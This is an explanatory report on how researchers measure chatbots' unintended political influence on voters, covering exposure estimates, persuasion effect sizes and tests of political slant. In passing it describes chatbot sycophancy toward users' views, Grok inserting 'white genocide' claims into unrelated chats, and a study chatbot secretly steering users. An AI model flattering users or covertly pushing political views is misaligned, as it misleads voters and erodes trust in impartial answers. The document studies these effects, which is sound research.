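# Measuring the Unintended Political Influence of Everyday Chatbot Use on Voters

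## What unintended influence is and how an effect on voters is measured

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. The best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to give useful answers. People use chatbots to write letters and computer code, find recipes and plan holidays, and some also ask about taxes, candidates and how to vote.

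Unintended influence is a change in a user's political views or vote that a chatbot causes without being instructed to. It is harder to study than deliberate persuasion because nobody chose a message whose effect researchers could measure. Most experiments have therefore studied deliberate persuasion. The studies that *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reviews all concern misuse, in which somebody prompts the model to persuade, and the paper found comparatively little work on persuasion that arises without such a prompt.

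### What a default chatbot is

Training shapes a chatbot's behaviour before any user talks to it. A system prompt then adds instructions at the start of every conversation, usually where the user can't see them. The system prompt in Claude's apps supplies current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually and objectively, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*.

A default chatbot is one used as its maker ships it, with no added instruction to favour a political side. Its built-in instructions may still include many about politics. For example, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) has a section on "evenhandedness" that instructs the model to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics. If a user asks for a persuasive text, the model is instructed to write it and then end with opposing perspectives or disputes about the evidence.

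OpenAI also commits in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. But it acknowledges in the same document that training can "inadvertently teach behavior inconsistent with the Model Spec", the company's published rules for its models. A political lean that training introduces by accident is the main suspected cause in any case of unintended influence.

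Researchers can measure the political lean of a chatbot's answer, but they usually can't tell from the answer alone whether anyone intended it. Outsiders therefore have to take some claims about intent on trust. For example, Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt for each current model, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, but it doesn't publish the other versions.

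### Three cases

Suppose a voter asks a default chatbot whether a proposed wealth tax would work. The answer gives four arguments for the tax and one against, and the voter comes away slightly more in favor of it. This shift in the voter's view is unintended influence. If the voter's view had stayed the same, the answer would still have been one-sided, but it would not have influenced the voter. *Emergent Persuasion* distinguishes the two by using the term "persuasion attempt" whenever a model argues one side, whether or not the reader's belief changes.

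If the company had instead added a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to favour the tax, the voter might see the same words and change their view by the same amount, but this would be secret, instructed persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite a real episode to illustrate what companies could do to steer their users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The researchers then built a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The users had not asked for persuasion, but the researchers intended it, so the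 experiment bears on unintended influence only indirectly.

If a chatbot gives the wrong polling date, a voter may turn up a day late and lose their vote without having changed any opinions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets two standards for answers about elections, accuracy and impartiality, and a wrong date fails only the first. The error may occur because the model's knowledge is out of date. Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at June 2026 and instructs it to warn users that things may have changed since then.

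Error and influence sometimes overlap. A false figure for the cost of the wealth tax could turn a reader against it. Even wrong dates could skew a result if they reached one party's supporters more often than the other's.

### How an answer could move someone without anyone intending it

The most obvious route to unintended influence is slant, a systematic lean in a chatbot's answers towards one party, candidate or policy side. The lean has to be systematic to matter, because a chatbot that favours rent control on Monday and opposes it on Tuesday will push different users in different directions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, argues that political bias in a model affects its answers on political and moral topics even where the user cannot see the bias.

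An answer can also favor one side through its choice of facts, even if every sentence is true. An account of the wealth tax that focuses on what the revenue would pay for leaves a different impression from one that focuses on investors moving abroad. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested this with seemingly neutral chatbots that framed the US budget in terms of a value such as fiscal conservatism. The study concluded that subtle framing can shape civic judgments without misinformation or open partisanship. However, the researchers chose those frames deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often a default chatbot frames its answers this way.

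The remaining route is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the views it infers the user holds. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some researchers measure it as agreement with false claims and others as support for a user's existing political views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* traces the habit to training meant to make chatbots helpful and engaging, so it can appear in political conversations without anyone intending it. A study of personal advice, described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, found that models were 49 percent more likely than humans to affirm the user's point of view.

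Sycophancy pushes people further toward the views they already hold. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* bases the finding in its title on three experiments with 3,285 people. A conservative and a progressive who each get agreement from the same chatbot may both become more confident and still vote as they would have anyway.

### From an answer to an election result

Political scientists often split persuasion into two steps: a voter must receive a message and must then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this to chatbots, and complained that most studies measure only the second step. An election adds a further requirement, since the change has to survive until the vote. The chain can be written as a product:

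**net shift in the vote = share of voters exposed × average directional shift in vote choice per exposed voter × share of that shift lasting to election day**

Exposure means that a user meets political content in a chatbot's answers. Having an account or asking only about non-political topics does not count. The middle factor is the change in support for one side, in percentage points, among the people who met such content. The last factor is persistence, the share of that change that remains later. Chen and colleagues give an example from instructed persuasion, in which a chatbot arguing for immigrants' access to public benefits moved attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points, or 57 percent, remained five weeks later. Because the factors multiply, the product is small if any one of them is near zero.

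The word "directional" is needed because opposite shifts cancel out. If chatbots move three in every hundred exposed voters from the left candidate to the right one, and another three the other way, six people have changed their vote but the result is the same. Sycophancy could therefore affect polarisation a good deal while having very little effect on who wins.

Multiplying exposure by the average shift gives the exact effect only if the shift is measured among the people who are exposed. Researchers may be tempted to take exposure from a survey and the shift from an experiment on different people. Suppose half of all voters follow politics closely, and 18 percent of them get political answers from a chatbot, which move them by 0.5 points on average. In the other half, only 2 percent get such answers, but they move by 4 points. Exposure across the electorate is then 10 percent. In an experiment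 that recruited equally from both halves, the average shift would be 2.25 points, and multiplying the two gives an effect of 0.225 points of the vote. Calculating the effect in each half separately and then combining them gives the true figure of 0.085 points.

Velez and colleagues think real users differ in roughly this way, because the people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. The error could also run in the opposite direction if people ask chatbots about an election because they are undecided. Timing also links the factors, since the effect of an answer read the day before the election only has to last until the next day to influence the vote.

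### What researchers count as an effect

Few studies observe how people vote. Most use an attitude scale, on which people state how far they agree with a policy, often from 1 to 5. Others ask people to rate a candidate, on a similar short scale or on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Researchers can also measure vote intention, which is how a person says they will vote, and turnout, which is whether they vote at all. In the United States, official records show turnout for each person. Recorded votes decide elections, but the secret ballot hides how each person voted, so researchers can measure an effect on these votes only by treating some whole areas and not others and comparing the official counts.

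A one-point change in a candidate's rating on a 100-point scale does not translate directly into a one-percentage-point change in votes. Someone who rates one candidate at 70 and the rival at 40 can raise the rival's rating by five points and still vote the same way. Suppose 1,000 voters all raise their rating of a candidate by two points, but only ten of them had rated the two candidates within two points of each other. At most ten votes would change, or one percent of the total. In a polarised electorate, where few people rate the candidates similarly, a visible change in ratings can barely affect the vote.

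To compare results across scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. For a vote split evenly between two candidates, the SD is 50 percentage points, so one point equals 0.02 SD. Converting between attitude scales and votes is less straightforward, because a yes-or-no measure captures a shift in attitude only if it changes the person's answer. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of secret steering moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, and one open conversation in which a chatbot argued against the participant's view moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. When the researchers recoded one question as a yes-or-no vote, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The second effect was now about 21 times the first, although the 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

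### Random assignment and the people a treatment never reaches

People who ask chatbots about politics already differ from people who do not in age, interest and much else, so comparing the two groups is a poor measure of the chatbots' effect. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to the treatment or to a comparison, often a placebo chat on an unrelated topic. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment, provided that people do not tailor their answers to the researchers' expectations or drop out unevenly.

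In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign 1,000 of 2,000 voters to receive a chatbot for a month and the other 1,000 to go without. At the end, 520 people in the chatbot group intend to vote for a wealth tax, compared with 500 in the other group. The difference of 2 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the chatbot, including those who never discussed politics with it, with everyone assigned to go without.

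Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 ever had a political conversation with the chatbot. Dividing 2 points by 0.40 gives 5 points, the effect among those reached. This assumes that having the chatbot changes views only through those conversations, which would be false if, say, people with a chatbot also stopped reading the news. It also assumes that being assigned the chatbot did not stop anyone from having political conversations with a chatbot that they would otherwise have had. Comparing the 400 with the other 600 would not be a substitute, because the 400 chose to talk about politics.

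Velez and colleagues made the same calculation with real data. Their intention-to-treat effect was 0.034 SD. Assignment raised the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect among those reached was 0.068 SD.

An effect among those reached can serve as the middle factor in the chain if it is an effect on votes and was measured in the right people. An intention-to-treat effect already includes the exposure that occurred in the study, so multiplying it by exposure again counts exposure twice. It also reflects anything the study did to raise exposure, such as Velez and colleagues paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

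### How large is large? Two yardsticks from campaigns

Political campaigns are the usual comparison, because they try hard to change votes and researchers have tested them many times. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, a new national sample watched either current campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance, then answered a short survey. Across the 49 campaign advertisements tested, the average effect on a candidate's rating was 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on vote intention was 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They had expected ratings to change more easily than vote intention. A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and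 Vavreck (2020)*, corrects eight figures in the paper but does not change these averages.

These are the effects of one extra advertisement, measured within minutes, on people who had already lived through months of campaigning, so the fair comparison is with one chatbot answer. Measuring the effect of one advertisement or one answer doesn't show what a hundred would do, and Coppock and colleagues say their data cannot settle how the effects add up. A larger archive points to similarly sized differences between advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which covers 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 with over 500,000 respondents, found "small but meaningful variation" in how well advertisements persuade.

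The other benchmark, from outside the survey, is the effect of campaign contact on voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising with nine new studies of doorstep canvassing. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman describe this as one voter persuaded in 800 and call it "substantively zero". Experiments that compared official precinct counts rather than survey answers found an average effect of −0.02 points.

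Kalla and Broockman's result has exceptions that matter for chatbots. Contact long before a general election often moved people when researchers measured the effect immediately, by about 2 points on average, but the effect had gone wherever researchers measured it again later. In votes on ballot measures, where people have no party label to guide them, the average effect was 3.2 points and clearly above zero. Their explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election voters have the party label and have heard both sides, so one more message adds little. If they are right, a default chatbot's answer about a local tax referendum could change a vote more easily than its answer about a presidential candidate, and an estimate from one kind of contest can't be assumed to apply to the other.

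## How often voters talk to chatbots about politics

Researchers can measure exposure, the first factor in the chain, by surveying people to find the share who use chatbots for politics. They can also use chatbot companies' records to find the share of conversations that are about politics. The two shares can differ more than tenfold without contradicting each other, because a person may have hundreds of conversations with a chatbot and mention an election in only one.

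### What people tell pollsters

By February 2026, 49 percent of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024, as Guskin and Schreier (2026) reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. The 2026 figure comes from a survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan US research organisation. Pew also found that 13 percent use chatbots to get news. This is only a rough measure of exposure to politics, because news includes sport and celebrity trials, and someone who asks how a wealth tax works may not think of the answer as news.

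In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections, according to Van Green (2026) in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. These people made up 15 percent of chatbot users, and the share was 11 percent among adults under 50 and 4 percent among older adults, according to a local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

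Among those using chatbots for election information, 76 percent had looked for candidates' positions and 71 percent had checked claims they came across elsewhere. Forty percent wanted practical information, such as where to vote, and 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. The people who wanted help choosing make up about 3 percent of all adults. That estimate is rough because only 427 respondents were using chatbots for election information, and the margin of error for this group was 5.7 percentage points.

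Pew's 8 percent may understate exposure by Election Day, because the survey closed 16 days earlier and some people look up candidates only when they have the ballot in front of them. The figure also covers all adults, not just voters, and fewer than half of American adults vote in a typical midterm. The share among voters could be lower, because young adults use chatbots more but vote less, or higher, because people who look up candidates are probably more likely than others to vote.

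Other polls give higher figures. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that the firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters in May 2026 which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. Fifteen percent said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, and 58 percent said they were very unlikely to. Respondents were saying what they expected to do, six months before the election. Change Research also recruited them through online advertisements and text messages, while Pew uses a panel of randomly selected adults. The difference between 15 percent in May and 8 percent in October therefore does not show that interest fell.

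Undecided voters are the easiest to persuade, but Change Research found that they were less likely than decided voters to expect to ask a chatbot about candidates. Only 9 percent of those undecided about their vote for Congress expected to use one, compared with 15 percent of Democratic voters and 17 percent of Republican voters. The undecided were less likely to plan on using any of the sources in the poll. This fits the view of Velez and colleagues that the people who raise politics with chatbots tend to be the most politically engaged.

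The highest estimate comes from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults in March 2026. Fifty-six percent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44 percent who do. About 24 percent use them to check facts, 23 percent to read up on a current issue and 8 percent to find material to win an argument. However, the question asked why people use chatbots to learn about politics, with "never" as one of the possible answers, so anyone who had done it once could reasonably have picked a reason. Pew found a month earlier that only 49 percent of adults had ever used a chatbot for anything, so Verasight's figure would mean that about nine in ten chatbot users consult them about politics. The figure is more believable as the share of adults who have ever done so than as the share who do so regularly.

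*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a survey of 2,499 adults around the July 2024 general election. It found that 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to find information directly relevant to their electoral choice. The 13 percent is higher than Pew's 8 percent for the United States two years later, even though chatbots had spread in the meantime. The British wording may explain part of the gap, because a voter who asks about immigration policy could call that relevant to their choice without calling it information about the election.

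Even within a single survey, the share of people who get news from chatbots depends on which answers count. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 3 percent of US adults in August 2026 got news from chatbots often, 12 percent sometimes, 20 percent rarely and 65 percent never. The figure usually quoted is the 15 percent who did so at least sometimes, up from 9 percent in 2025. Including those who answered "rarely" raises it to 35 percent. The lower figure is more useful for most questions about news habits, but the higher one may matter for elections, because someone who asks a chatbot about politics once a year could do so the night before voting.

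### What the usage records show

Usage records don't depend on memory, because they contain what people typed. Anthropic studies them with Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each one. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company applied it to 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75 percent of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes following the news, doing policy research for work and navigating government services. Only 0.51 percent of US conversations in the app were specifically about elections or voting.

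Requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent of US conversations, or roughly one in fifty of those about elections. In a sample of this size, that is a few dozen conversations at most. Pew found that 40 percent of people using chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to choose, but the two figures measure different things. Pew counted people rather than conversations, so someone who asked ten factual questions and one question about choosing would be in the 40 percent. Asking how to choose is also a broader request than asking whom or what to vote for.

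According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 percent of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting. The election share had grown about tenfold since September, while other political conversation stayed at around 5 percent, so almost all of the increase in political conversation was about the election. Some of these conversations must have come too late to affect a vote, since many Americans vote early and others may have been asking about results.

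Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. But people asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. If chatbots' answers affect voters the way campaign contact did in Kalla and Broockman's research, they are also most likely to change votes on ballot measures.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, used a chatbot to decide how to vote in a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Few voters would have watched the whole video, and school board races get little news coverage that could correct a misleading answer.

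Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025 and mostly with ChatGPT. Zu had two language models classify users' messages, counting as political any message that dealt with public power or government, including a request to draft a complaint to an agency. Politics appeared in 3.9 percent of conversations overall, but the share ranged from 3.3 to 18.7 percent across the collections, which gathered conversations in different ways. One consists of conversations that users chose to publish through share links, and people may be more willing to share an argument about a president than a request for a recipe. Zu warns that none of the collections is a representative sample of users or voters.

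The users in Zu's data mostly wanted information, drafts or help with documents, and rarely stated opinions. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, US users became more likely to express opinions, and their language became more emotional and ideologically extreme, though the political share of their conversations did not rise substantially. Conversations outside the United States showed no comparable change. A chatbot needs some sign of what a user thinks to be sycophantic, and a practical request reveals less of that than an angry message about the result. This shift came after the vote, but a dramatic event during a campaign might have a similar effect.

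### Why one company's records give both 0.5 and 5.75 percent

An earlier analysis of Claude conversations appears to put the share about politics at less than a tenth of Anthropic's September figure. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used the Anthropic Economic Index, a public dataset that summarises conversations by topic, month and place. In April and May 2026, "politics and public record" accounted for about half a percent of US conversations and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing.

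The difference comes mainly from how the two methods label a conversation. The Economic Index assigns each one to its primary topic, while Anthropic's September analysis counted every conversation that touched on politics. A student's request for help with an essay on immigration law would probably count as homework in the Index but as politics in the September analysis. The Index also has separate topics for geopolitics and taxes, which shrinks its politics category further.

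The Index's 0.5 percent nearly matches the 0.51 percent for elections and voting in September, but this is a coincidence. The first figure covers politics as a main topic in spring, while the second covers only elections in the weeks before a national vote. The relevant figure for unintended influence lies somewhere between the narrow and broad categories. The essay on immigration law could shift the student's views, but a question about renewing a passport probably wouldn't shift anyone's.

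Free Systems also found that nearly half of the political requests led to an explanation and more than 20 percent to an analysis or summary. Only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation. Most exposure to politics in chatbots is therefore an account of the facts, so any influence would have to come largely from what the account includes and how it frames the issue.

### What a primary election does to the political share

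U.S. states hold primaries, the elections that choose party candidates, on different dates. Free Systems used these differences in timing to estimate how much an election increases political use of chatbots. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May 2026, and eight of them had enough political conversations in the dataset to compare April with May. In those eight, the share of conversations that were political rose from about 0.4 percent to about 0.5 percent.

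A nationwide news story could have caused the same rise, so Free Systems also looked at 22 states with later primaries, where the political share barely changed. Subtracting the change in these states from the change in the May states gave an estimated effect of about 0.1 percentage points, or 20 percent. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer if the political share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the May primaries.

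With only eight states, the result could still have been luck. Free Systems found no similar rise in related topics such as geopolitics, personal finance and news writing. It then repeated the calculation for 210 topics, and only two rose more in the May states than politics did. If primaries had no effect and every topic were equally likely to have any rank, politics would rank in the top three about 1.4 percent of the time.

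The true effect may be larger than 20 percent, because Google searches about primaries were already high in the May states during April, so the "before" month probably included some election talk. The rise was largest in Oregon, where about 37 percent of adults voted, the highest turnout among the May states. Because general elections draw more voters than primaries, Free Systems projected from Oregon's rise that politics would reach about 0.7 percent of conversations in November. Anthropic's Election Day figures aren't comparable with this projection because they cover a single day and use the broader way of counting. But in both the primaries and the midterms, exposure was concentrated close to the vote, when an answer's effect has little time to fade.

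### From conversations to people

A reader commenting on Free Systems' analysis pointed out that one user might start many conversations on the same topic, which makes the share of conversations a poor guide to the number of people. A simple calculation shows how the two are related. Suppose that each conversation has a 0.5 percent chance of being about an election. The chance that a given conversation is about something else is then 0.995, and the chance that all 60 of a person's conversations are about something else is 0.995 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 0.74. That leaves a 26 percent chance of at least one election conversation:

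**1 − 0.995^60 ≈ 0.26**

A typical ChatGPT user could plausibly have about 60 conversations, on any topic, during a twelve-week campaign season. Zu cites OpenAI figures for July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If a conversation takes five messages on average, that is about five conversations a week, or 60 in twelve weeks.

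The table applies the same formula to the three shares in Anthropic's September sample, with the election share rounded to 0.5 percent.

| Type of conversation | Share of conversations | Chance of at least one in 10 | In 60 | In 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| About elections or voting | 0.5% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| Touches on politics broadly | 5.75% | 45% | 97% | over 99.9% |

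On these numbers, nearly everyone who uses a chatbot regularly would encounter some political content over an election season, but very few would ask how to vote. The formula assumes that conversations are independent, so that asking about an election once does not make a person more likely to ask again, and that everyone raises elections at the same rate. Both assumptions are unrealistic, and correcting them usually lowers the estimated number of people who have these conversations.

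Suppose instead that a tenth of users are political enthusiasts who raise an election in 4.1 percent of their conversations, and that everyone else does so in 0.1 percent. The overall rate is still 0.5 percent. Over 60 conversations, 92 percent of the enthusiasts have at least one about an election, but only 6 percent of the others do. That amounts to 14 percent of all users, compared with 26 percent if everyone raised elections at the same rate. If the enthusiasts had all the election conversations, the figure would fall to just under 10 percent.

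The 14 percent is close to Pew's October figure, when 15 percent of chatbot users said they were using chatbots for election information. A survey figure of 15 percent and a usage figure of half a percent can therefore both be right. Many other splits would fit Pew's figure equally well, so the match does not show that a tenth of users are enthusiasts.

In this example, the enthusiasts have 82 percent of the election conversations. Counting conversations would mostly capture people with firm views, whose views a chatbot's answer is least likely to change. The 6 percent of other users who ask about an election once might matter more to the result, although they would account for only a small share of the records.

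Differences in how much people use chatbots have a similar effect. If nine in ten users had 20 conversations each and the rest had 420, the average would still be 60, but the share with at least one election conversation would be 17 percent. Timing has the opposite effect for people who use chatbots on Election Day. At that day's rate of about 5 percent, someone who has two conversations is about as likely to discuss the election as someone who has twenty in September.

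### How the counts could be wrong

Surveys depend on what people remember and how they understand the question. Someone who asked a chatbot in August why rents were rising may have forgotten by October, or may not think of it as a question about the election. Either would make the survey figure too low. Careless or fake respondents can make it too high. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents among the reasons polling will be difficult. They distort the result most when the true share is small. If 5 percent of real people used chatbots for election information and 3 percent of the sample were fake respondents who always answered yes, the survey would report almost 8 percent. Pew's random recruitment gives it some protection, while surveys that recruit through online advertisements are more exposed.

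The most detailed usage records come from Anthropic, and Claude's users may not resemble the public. Business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business together make up over 18 percent of US conversations with Claude, according to Free Systems. People who use a chatbot mainly for work might raise politics less often than people who use one to pass the time, or they might follow politics more closely. Google has published a report on Gemini use, but Free Systems found it too coarse to identify political uses. Zu's 3.9 percent, which comes mostly from ChatGPT and also uses a broad definition, is at least the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's 5.75 percent.

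The labels are another source of error, because a language model assigns them. Mislabelling one conversation in 10,000 would hardly change the 5.75 percent for politics broadly. But if the model wrongly labelled that conversation as a request for voting advice, that would be enough to produce the whole 0.01 percent for that category.

Neither the surveys nor the chatbot records capture the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77 percent of US adults see them at least sometimes. A voter who types a candidate's name into Google and reads the summary may truthfully tell a pollster that they have never asked a chatbot about politics. The summary may also be all they read. Lieb (2025) found in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that people who saw an AI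 summary in March 2025 clicked through to other websites less often than those who did not.

In the Change Research poll, 62 percent of registered voters said they were likely to use Google Search to learn about candidates, while 15 percent expected to ask a chatbot. Caucus AI notes that it is unclear how many political searches produce an AI summary. If a quarter of those likely to use Google saw one about a candidate, summaries would reach about 16 percent of registered voters, slightly more than the share who expected to ask a chatbot. These readers would see a few sentences rather than hold a conversation, but some would be people who never chose to consult an AI.

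## Which way chatbots' political answers lean

Most tests have found that chatbots lean left when they answer political questions. But the size of the lean varies greatly with the method, and audits of voting advice have found distortions that help particular parties rather than the left or right as a whole.

### Four ways to measure slant

The simplest method is to give a chatbot a political questionnaire written for people and ask it to agree or disagree with each statement. Researchers score the answers on a scale and compare the model's total with the positions of parties or voters. In February and March 2026, for example, Danish researchers tested several leading models on statements from online quizzes that match voters with candidates, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). They placed the answers on an economic scale and on another running from libertarian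 to authoritarian, and advised against using chatbots for political advice.

Few users ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so other researchers let the model answer in its own words. People or other language models then classify each answer as leaning left, leaning right or giving both sides. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested six models this way for The Washington Post. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, published by The Decoder, reports that 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 50 percent even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles. All these percentages would fit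 a set of 30 questions. If so, Claude gave only one more such answer than Grok.

This method depends on reliable raters. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used three language models to classify answers as for, against or neutral on an issue. When the answers came from closed-source models, two raters chose the same category only 40 to 58 percent of the time. Raters choosing at random would agree about a third of the time.

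With paired prompts, researchers do not have to decide where the political centre lies. They write the same request twice, once from each side, such as "explain why rent control works" and "explain why rent control fails", and compare the two answers for length, evidence and willingness to help. A detailed essay for one side and a single sentence for the other would count as slant.

The last method is to have ordinary people rate the slant of chatbots' answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to rate the answers. In all, 10,007 people saw answers side by side, without the models' names, and made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

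*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reported that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Democrats should have seen a slant to the right if people simply called any answer they disliked biased. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, and xAI's models had the second-largest perceived slant despite the company's promises of unbiased output. The method's main weakness, which Hall acknowledges, is that a factually correct answer may not look neutral to the people rating it.

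### How the form of the question changes the verdict

Suppose a researcher asks a model to agree or disagree that the death penalty should be abolished. The model agrees, and the researcher records a left-wing answer. A user then asks the same model, "What are the arguments about the death penalty?" The answer covers wrongful convictions, deterrence and victims' families, as well as disagreement among the states. A rater would record that it presented both sides. The forced choice shows which side the model picks when it has to pick one, but the open answer is closer to what a voter would read.

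Open-ended answers can also be slanted. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Users rated this answer as left-leaning.

Swiss citizens vote on many individual policies, which allows a larger test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting aid, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models leaned left, but when he asked them to vote on real referendums, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative, which looks more like a bias toward the status quo than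 toward one side. Some models' answers also changed with the language of the question. One Mistral model gave consistent answers across languages only half the time, compared with 98 percent for GPT-5.4.

A model's questionnaire score may also be a poor guide to how it handles other tasks. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that questionnaire scores did not significantly predict the mistakes models made when classifying political bias in text.

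The Washington Post let models write their own answers in its test but limited them to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. This left little room to present two sides, so it may have pushed models towards choosing one. A benchmark by the company Vetto tests whether models stay neutral while a user with known political views keeps pressing them. Four models were in both tests, though Vetto used a preview version of Gemini.

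| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post) | Neutrality scenarios passed on one attempt (Vetto) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |

Gemini was the most balanced of the four chatbots in the Post's test but had the lowest pass rate in Vetto's. A model can cover both sides of a question and still give in when a user argues with it, so neither ranking shows which chatbot is the most neutral overall.

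### What the companies' own scores count

In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its test of political even-handedness. The test uses paired prompts, and a language model grades the answers. A high score means the model usually gave both sides similar help. The score doesn't measure which side the remaining answers favoured.

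The score also depends on which model grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two graders, Claude and a GPT model. Claude put more weight than the GPT model did on whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation. It failed some pairs in which both sides received useful help but one answer was clearer and more persuasive.

A chatbot could get a perfect score on paired prompts and still be slanted. It might write equally good essays for and against rent control when users ask for them, but list three benefits and one drawback when a user asks whether rent control is a good idea. So Anthropic's 95 percent score doesn't contradict the Post's finding that 43 percent of a later Claude model's answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

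The difference may also come partly from how the Post reached the models. It used the companies' interfaces for software developers. These normally leave out the consumer app's system prompt, which in Claude's case includes instructions on evenhandedness. Westwood and colleagues found that a short request for neutrality made answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, so the Post's figures may overstate the slant that people using the apps would see.

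OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes how the company tests its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrased with varying political slants, and scores the answers on five kinds of bias. OpenAI chooses the questions and defines the bias itself. Anthropic does the same for its own test, but it has published its questions and method so that others can repeat the test.

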